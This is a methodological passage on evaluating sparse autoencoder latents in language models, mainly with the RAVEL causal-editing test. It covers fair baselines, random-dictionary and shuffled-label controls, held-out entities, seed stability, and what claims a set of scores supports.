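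*From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces MFA, an unsupervised method that describes activations by regions, each with a centre and its own directions of local variation. With the same kind of mask, MFA components beat SAE latents by up to 15 points on MCQA, and on Gemma they nearly matched neurons. But MFA's scores are for the validation split, and MFA was fitted to the benchmark's training split, whereas the SAEs came from public collections. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from being fitted to this kind of prompt. Training an SAE on the same split would show how much of the gap this explains.

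Muratore and Mathis question how much supervision learned directions need. Their method learns a small subspace, as DAS does, but takes its target answers from the language model itself. The researcher lists the candidate answers to each prompt, and the model's probabilities for them, rescaled to add up to 1, form a "reading". If the model gives 0.70 to the second letter and 0.05 to each of the other three, the reading is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). After the position is swapped, the reading for the base question should match the source's, even if the two questions use different letters and the model answered the source question incorrectly.

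On MIB, this method performs about as well as supervised alignment when data and training are matched. It also recovers most of the performance without a list of prepared pairs, which Muratore and Mathis credit to a larger pool of source prompts. Access to more sources gives a method an advantage unrelated to its units. The researcher still has to name the variable and, on RAVEL, mark which prompts are about it.

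### Rules for a fair comparison

1. **Use the same selector for every set of units.** *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) compares SAE latents with masks over neurons and with DAS, but identifies the latents in a separate step after training the SAE. A gap between its SAE and neuron scores could come from the units or from the way they were chosen. Training the same mask over the latents would separate the two.

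2. **Use the same data.** Every method should get the same training pairs and the same pool of source prompts. The data behind the units matters too. If the SAE learned from general text and the principal components from the task, the researcher should add components computed on general text, or an SAE trained on the task.

3. **Give each method the same tuning budget.** This means the same number of learning rates, penalties and random seeds, with the winner chosen on validation data. The layer and token belong in this search. Equal numbers of epochs are not enough if one method is still improving when training stops, so each should run until its validation score levels off.

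4. **Compare scores at matched set sizes.** Twenty latents, twenty neurons and twenty learned directions can each change the vector in at most twenty dimensions, which makes the count a reasonable starting point. A penalty on the mask can produce sets of, say, 5, 20, 100 and 500 units, and DAS can learn subspaces of the same sizes. Since most latents in a set may be inactive on a given pair, the researcher should also report how far the swap moves the vector, as ‖x′ − x(base)‖ / ‖x(source) − x(base)‖. The full-vector baseline has a value of 1.

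5. **Include the full vector, and a swap of every latent.** The full vector shows how much of a score requires no separation of variables at all. Swapping every latent shows how much of that the SAE's reconstruction preserves. For a closer match, the researcher can train a neuron mask on the SAE's reconstructions, with ε treated as it is for the latents. Both masks then work with the same information, and a remaining difference comes from the units or from how well each mask was trained.

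## Controls to run and what to report

A fair comparison with neurons shows whether other units would have done better, but not where the SAE's score comes from. A Disentangle score of 0.72 could come from directions the SAE learned, from a mask that can be trained to select usable directions from any large dictionary, or from cities that appear in both the training and test pairs. Each control removes one of these sources and leaves the rest of the evaluation unchanged.

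### The same selector on a random dictionary

The most direct control replaces the SAE with a dictionary that has learned less, then runs the same selector on it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues use three such dictionaries:

- **Frozen Decoder**: the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen Encoder**: the encoder weights stay random, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
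- **Soft-Frozen Decoder**: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, with 32 latents for every dimension of the activation vector, and then trained a mask for RAVEL. The table gives Disentangle scores for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token. On average, 160 latents were active per token. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation over three seeds.

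| Dictionary | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.512 ± 0.011 | 0.533 ± 0.015 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.509 ± 0.010 | 0.519 ± 0.009 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.641 ± 0.027 | 0.492 ± 0.002 | 0.492 ± 0.005 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.554 ± 0.028 | 0.493 ± 0.002 | 0.491 ± 0.005 |

Of the baselines Korznikov and colleagues tested, only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the fully trained SAE on causal editing, though their abstract reports the match (0.73 versus 0.72) for the baselines in general. At layer 12, the SAE with entirely random directions scored 0.17 lower than the trained one. The trained SAE scored significantly higher in 20 of the 30 significance tests on causal editing, and none of those 20 involved the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

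The last two columns provide little evidence about whether training matters. Almost every score there is close to 0.5, the score for a swap that changes nothing, so even the trained SAEs barely worked.

How random is the Soft-Frozen Decoder? A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. If the model stores the country along u, the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn each latent a long way towards a useful direction without breaking the constraint. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to align fully with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment.

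When the limit was tightened to a minimum cosine of 0.90, the RAVEL score was 0.712, and at 0.95 it was 0.681. At 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, yet the score stayed well above that of the Frozen Decoder. A small amount of learning therefore seems to be enough to get most of the RAVEL score.

Three seeds are also too few to show that two dictionaries are equally good. Calculated from the published standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs at layer 12 extends about 0.1 in each direction.

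There seems to be no published rebuttal yet. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, accepts the result and concludes, from this and other studies, that current tools cannot distinguish a trained dictionary from a matched baseline. The Frozen Decoder's score at layer 12 is an exception. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE, using several seeds, and interpreting the gap on each metric separately instead of declaring a pass or a fail.

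The random-dictionary control has to use the same selector as the main experiment, because a random dictionary scores closer to a trained one with some selectors than with others. When Korznikov and colleagues chose one latent per concept by mean difference, the Frozen Decoder reached a probing accuracy of 0.692, against 0.721 for the trained SAE. The gap was much wider on RAVEL, where they selected latents with a mask, so neither result can replace the other.

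### Checking that the test can detect a bad SAE

A random dictionary may also score well because the test is insensitive. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) checks for this by applying the same ablation test to a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one, on artificial data whose true features are known. For each of 22 features, the test zeroes the best-matching latent and computes the ratio of the effect on that feature to the effect on everything else. The test clearly detected the degraded SAE, which had a median ratio of 0, compared with 168.8 for the good one. In 17 of the 22 cases, the degraded SAE's matched latent never fired when the feature appeared alone, so zeroing it could have no effect.

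Other metrics fail such checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Some metrics dropped sharply without training, two hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

An easier check is to score an SAE at several points during its training, since the score should generally rise. Chanin found that TPP fell during training for every SAE tested when it used 50 or more latents, and that SCR fell even at its standard setting of 10. SCR's correlation with a ground-truth measure also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the same base-model architecture. Chanin advises against using either benchmark. Researchers can still select latents by probe attribution, but should not rely on SCR or TPP to show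 that the selection worked.

### SAEs on a randomly initialised model

A control can also randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using 100 million tokens. They trained one set on the finished model and another on the same model with its random initial weights. Comparing the two sets tests whether a metric's scores depend on what the language model has learned or only on properties of the text and the SAE.

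Besides SCR and TPP, the comparison covered sparse probing. The finished model's SAEs did much better on it than the random model's, which performed about as well as probing the activation vector's own values, or worse. When a language model judged the latents' descriptions, the finished model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the random model's, and both scored much higher than descriptions of individual activation values. A description that predicts when a latent fires is therefore weak evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned.

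Karvonen and colleagues give three reasons for caution when comparing SAEs on a finished model with SAEs on a random one. They designed the metrics to compare SAEs on the same model, not on two very different ones. The baselines for probing also differ, since a probe on the full activation vector is right 94% of the time on the finished model and 84% on the random one. The unlearning and feature absorption metrics do not apply to the random model because both require abilities it lacks.

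Random weights still pass on information about which words are in the input, and words alone can often reveal a text's language or topic. This could explain a figure as high as 84% for a model with random weights. A latent that detects French cities in such a model would be responding to their names.

This comparison leaves out RAVEL because a random model does not complete "Paris is in the country of" with "France", so a swap has no correct answer to change. The control for a causal test like RAVEL should be a random dictionary on the real model. A random model is a useful control when latents are selected by labelled texts or descriptions.

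### Shuffled labels and targets

Shuffling tests whether a selector would find something even if there were nothing to find. For a selector that uses labelled examples, the researcher randomly reassigns the country labels among the cities, keeping the number of cities per country the same, and repeats the whole selection. The idea has a precedent in research on probes. Guo and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019) for distinguishing what a representation encodes from what a probe learns.

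Suppose 60 latents pass the cut-off with the real labels, and an average of 6 pass across many shuffles of the labels. Then about 10% of the 60 are probably chance matches. If an average of 50 pass with shuffled labels, the selection is mostly noise.

A formal correction can do a similar job. With 16,384 unrelated latents and a significance threshold of 0.05, about 819 would pass by chance. Guo and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

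pᵢ ≤ (i/N) × q

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the N latents by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest i for which the ith p-value is at most q × i/N. It then selects the first i latents. Under standard assumptions, at most a share q of the selected latents will be false discoveries on average. With q = 0.05 and N = 16,384, selecting 100 latents requires the hundredth p-value to be at most 0.0003.

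Both methods protect against chance associations, but not against real associations with the wrong concept. Latent C, which represents "French", would pass because French cities activate it. Guo and colleagues also point out that controlling selection errors does not test a latent's effect under intervention.

Shuffling the targets is a less informative control for a learned mask than for DAS and non-linear methods, which can build new directions to fit the answers they receive. If each source city is given a false target, a swap from Tokyo might have to produce "Brazil". A mask can only move latents between their Paris and Tokyo values, which will rarely make the model answer "Brazil", so it would fail this test whether or not its normal score depended on overfitting.

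Shuffling which prompts should change makes more sense for a mask. The researcher randomly assigns half of each attribute's templates to one group and half to another, then trains the mask to change the answers in the first group and preserve those in the second. The correct answer is now "Japan" for one country template and "France" for another, so no set of country latents can get both right. Swapping all the latents or none of them scores about 0.5.

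A score well above 0.5 on the training templates means the mask can fit arbitrary group assignments. On new templates, also assigned to the groups at random, the score should be about 0.5. If it isn't, something is wrong with the split or the scoring.

### Random latents matched for firing rate

A random-latent control replaces the selected latents with randomly chosen ones from the same SAE. It rules out the possibility that any edit of similar size would have the same effect.

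Drawing random latents from the full set makes the control too easy to beat, since most latents are inactive on a given input. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* therefore samples random latents that are active on the test data. It applies the same interventions to them as to the selected latents, using the test examples on which each is most active. For RAVEL, the random set should contain as many latents as the selected set, and its latents should fire equally often at the last token of the city's name.

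Matching control latents on firing rate alone may not be enough. Noël found that zeroing a latent from the tenth that fire least often changed the activation vector by a median of 3.60 units, compared with 14.76 for the tenth that fire most often. Noël then compared rare latents in a trained dictionary with equally rare latents in a random one. Zeroing the trained latents had 0.68 times as much effect on the output as zeroing the random ones, but 1.69 times as much per unit of change in the activation vector. Both differences were statistically significant. Whether the trained latents look better or worse than random ones therefore depends on whether the comparison accounts for the size of the edit.

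The random latents also need to act at the same token as the selected ones. Researchers who ablate single latents in running text often measure the effect at the token where the latent fires most strongly, and that token differs between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point with slightly different settings. On Gemma-2-2B, only 13.9% of latents fired most strongly at the same token in two of the SAEs. Differences between the SAEs accounted for 7.6% of the variance in how strongly a given latent affected the output, and this share fell to about zero when he measured all six at the same tokens. RAVEL avoids the problem by fixing the token, and Noël makes no claims about interchange scores.

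A small random set will usually change almost nothing and score about 0.5 on Disentangle, so the comparison should use Cause and Isolation separately. Larger random sets are a more demanding control. Chaudhary and Geiger's country mask swapped about 70% of the active latents in one GPT-2 SAE, and swapping a random 70% might also change the country fairly often. If random sets scored close to the mask, calling the mask's latents "country latents" would be unjustified.

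### Entities and templates absent from selection

Testing on new pairs isn't enough if the same cities and templates appear in the training pairs. The researcher should divide the cities and the templates before making any pairs, then report the score for each combination. Here is an invented example:

| | Templates used in selection | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cities used in selection** | 0.78 | 0.76 |
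| **New cities** | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The mask works on new wording but not on new cities. It has probably picked latents that carry the country for the training cities and missed latents that carry it for other cities. A single score on a random split of the pairs would have been about 0.78 and hidden the problem.

Choices made before and after selection need separate data too. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided a million neutrino events into five parts:

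| Purpose | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | 75% |
| Checking its reconstruction and choosing its settings | 10% |
| Finding candidate latents | 7% |
| Testing whether they detect the concept | 6% |
| Testing their causal effects | 2% |

The SAE's settings were chosen without using any concept labels, so a good match with a concept could not come from picking the SAE that matched it best.

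Pairs that share a city are not independent, which also affects the margin of error. With 3,000 independent pairs, a share of about 0.7 would have a standard error of 0.008. The uncertainty is larger if the pairs come from a few hundred cities. The researcher can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole cities with replacement and recomputing the score each time.

### Repeating the selection

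Different runs can reach similar scores with different sets of latents. To check for this, the researcher repeats the selection with new random seeds and with new samples of training cities, then counts how many latents each pair of runs shares. Changing only the seed measures the randomness of training, while changing the cities also shows how much the set depends on the examples.

Large sets overlap a lot by chance. If two runs each choose k latents at random from N active ones, they will share k²/N on average. A corrected overlap subtracts this:

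corrected overlap = (shared − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical sets. In this example, the numbers of shared latents are invented:

| Active latents (N) | Chosen per run (k) | Shared | Raw overlap | Expected by chance | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 2 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 140 | 110 | 79% | 98 | 0.29 |

The larger sets look more stable but agree much less than the smaller ones once chance is taken into account.

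If scores are similar across runs but the selected sets differ, the SAE may contain several latents that have the same effect, or the sets may include many latents that have no effect. The researcher can distinguish these cases by scoring only the latents that appear in most runs, for example eight of ten. If this core scores as well as the full sets, the other latents were unnecessary. If it scores much worse, different sets of latents can produce the same result, and she can report that suitable sets exist but not that she has identified a unique set for the country.

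A new SAE is a harder test because latent 512 in one SAE has no connection to latent 512 in another. The researcher has to match latents by how similar their decoder directions are or by when they fire. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Noël, found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. Some of the similarity may be due to chance, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries. It found that with limited compute, the similarity between decoder directions could stay within 1.5% of the random level even though reconstruction seemed to have converged.

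Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues deal with this by training four SAEs with different seeds. They report specific latents from one SAE, but draw conclusions about the model only from findings that recur across SAEs. A RAVEL researcher could do the same by repeating the selection in each SAE and comparing the results for the country as a whole.

The training seed can also affect an SAE's score far more than the evaluation seed. When Chanin repeated the evaluation on one SAE, the standard deviation for Disentangle was 0.001. Across Korznikov and colleagues' three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.049 for the fully trained SAE at layer 12. Those seeds probably varied the SAE's training. If so, a gap of 0.03 between two SAE designs, with only one SAE trained for each, is very weak evidence that one design is better, however precisely each SAE was evaluated.

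### What a set of scores allows someone to claim

Suppose a researcher trains the same kind of mask on several sets of units and gets these Disentangle scores, which are invented for this example. The skyline score comes from training the directions and the mask together.

| Units | Score | Gain over no swap | Share of the skyline's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyline | 0.87 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Trained SAE | 0.72 | 0.22 | 59% |
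| Neurons | 0.70 | 0.20 | 54% |
| Random dictionary | 0.66 | 0.16 | 43% |
| No swap | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

The SAE achieves 59% of the skyline's gain over the no-swap score. Reporting that it reaches 83% of the skyline (0.72/0.87) would be misleading, because the no-swap score is already 57% of the skyline's.

The random dictionary gains 0.16, which is 73% of the SAE's gain of 0.22. Since a mask can achieve this gain with random directions, only the remaining 0.06 is evidence that the learned directions helped. Selection doesn't necessarily account for 73% of the trained SAE's gain, though, because its mask may work differently.

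Whether 0.06 is a real difference depends on how much the scores vary across training seeds. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.03 for both dictionaries, the 95% interval for the difference with three seeds each is about −0.01 to 0.13, which includes zero. With ten seeds each, the interval is about 0.03 to 0.09.

The SAE's lead over neurons is only 0.02. Neurons need no dictionary training, so most of the uncertainty comes from the SAE. Even with ten SAEs, the interval would run from just below zero to about 0.04.

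With ten seeds and a test on new cities and templates, the researcher could make these claims:

- **The SAE contains a set of latents that partly separates country from the other attributes.** The score supports this, provided that Cause and Isolation are both well above zero. A Disentangle score of 0.72 guarantees only that each is at least 0.44.
- **Learning the directions improved the score.** The gap of 0.06 supports this, but the improvement is modest.
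- **The model stores the country more separably than the SAE represents it.** The skyline supports this, if both masks trained for long enough and the skyline also held up on new cities.

She could not claim that the SAE is better than neurons or that someone without the answers could have found these latents. To call a particular group "the country latents", she would also need repeated runs to select similar sets and matched random latents to score clearly worse.

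### A reporting form

The form below has one row for each choice that can change a score. Its entries cover the RAVEL test in SAEBench, as described by Karvonen and colleagues. The last column lists what their description omits.

| Item | Published | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector** | A mask trained for two epochs to change the target attribute and preserve others | Starting values; any penalty on set size; whether the final mask is rounded to 0 or 1 |
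| **Model and location** | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, last token of the entity's name | Why this layer suits these attributes |
| **Data and labels** | Cities and Nobel laureates, three attributes each; the 500 entities and 90 templates with the highest accuracy; 7,000 training examples, half for Cause and half for Isolation | Whether 7,000 is per attribute or per entity type; the model's accuracy after filtering |
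| **Splits** | 3,000 separate test examples | Whether test entities or templates also appear in training; any validation set |
| **Units searched** | SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents | How many latents are active on the task |
| **Units chosen** | – | Number of latents in each mask; how far the swap moves the vector |
| **Tuning runs** | One group of settings for all SAEs | Number of alternatives tried |
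| **Error term** | Omitted, because of its effect on the scores | Scores for each SAE with and without it |
| **Baselines** | Skyline of 0.87, trained for ten epochs; principal components computed from 200 million activations | Neurons; swapping the full vector; swapping every latent; swapping nothing |
| **Controls** | For other metrics, SAEs on a randomly initialised model | Shuffled targets; matched random latents; partly frozen dictionaries |
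| **Spread over seeds** | – | Variation between mask runs and between SAEs; overlap of the chosen sets |

The error term row also belongs under tuning, because Karvonen and colleagues left the term out after seeing how it affected the scores. That choice gives the sparse autoencoder a small advantage over a neuron mask, which has no error term to leave out.

SAEBench partly makes up for the missing seeds by testing each design at several levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this to anyone proposing a new SAE, because a consistent lead across many SAEs is less likely to be noise than a lead in one.

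Researchers often run controls without describing them, so the blanks do not mean that anyone skipped a check. The two missing details that matter most for interpreting the scores are whether test cities also appear in training and how many of the active latents each mask swaps. Karvonen and colleagues have published their code and say they will release their SAEs, so other researchers should be able to count the selected latents and rerun the test on new cities.
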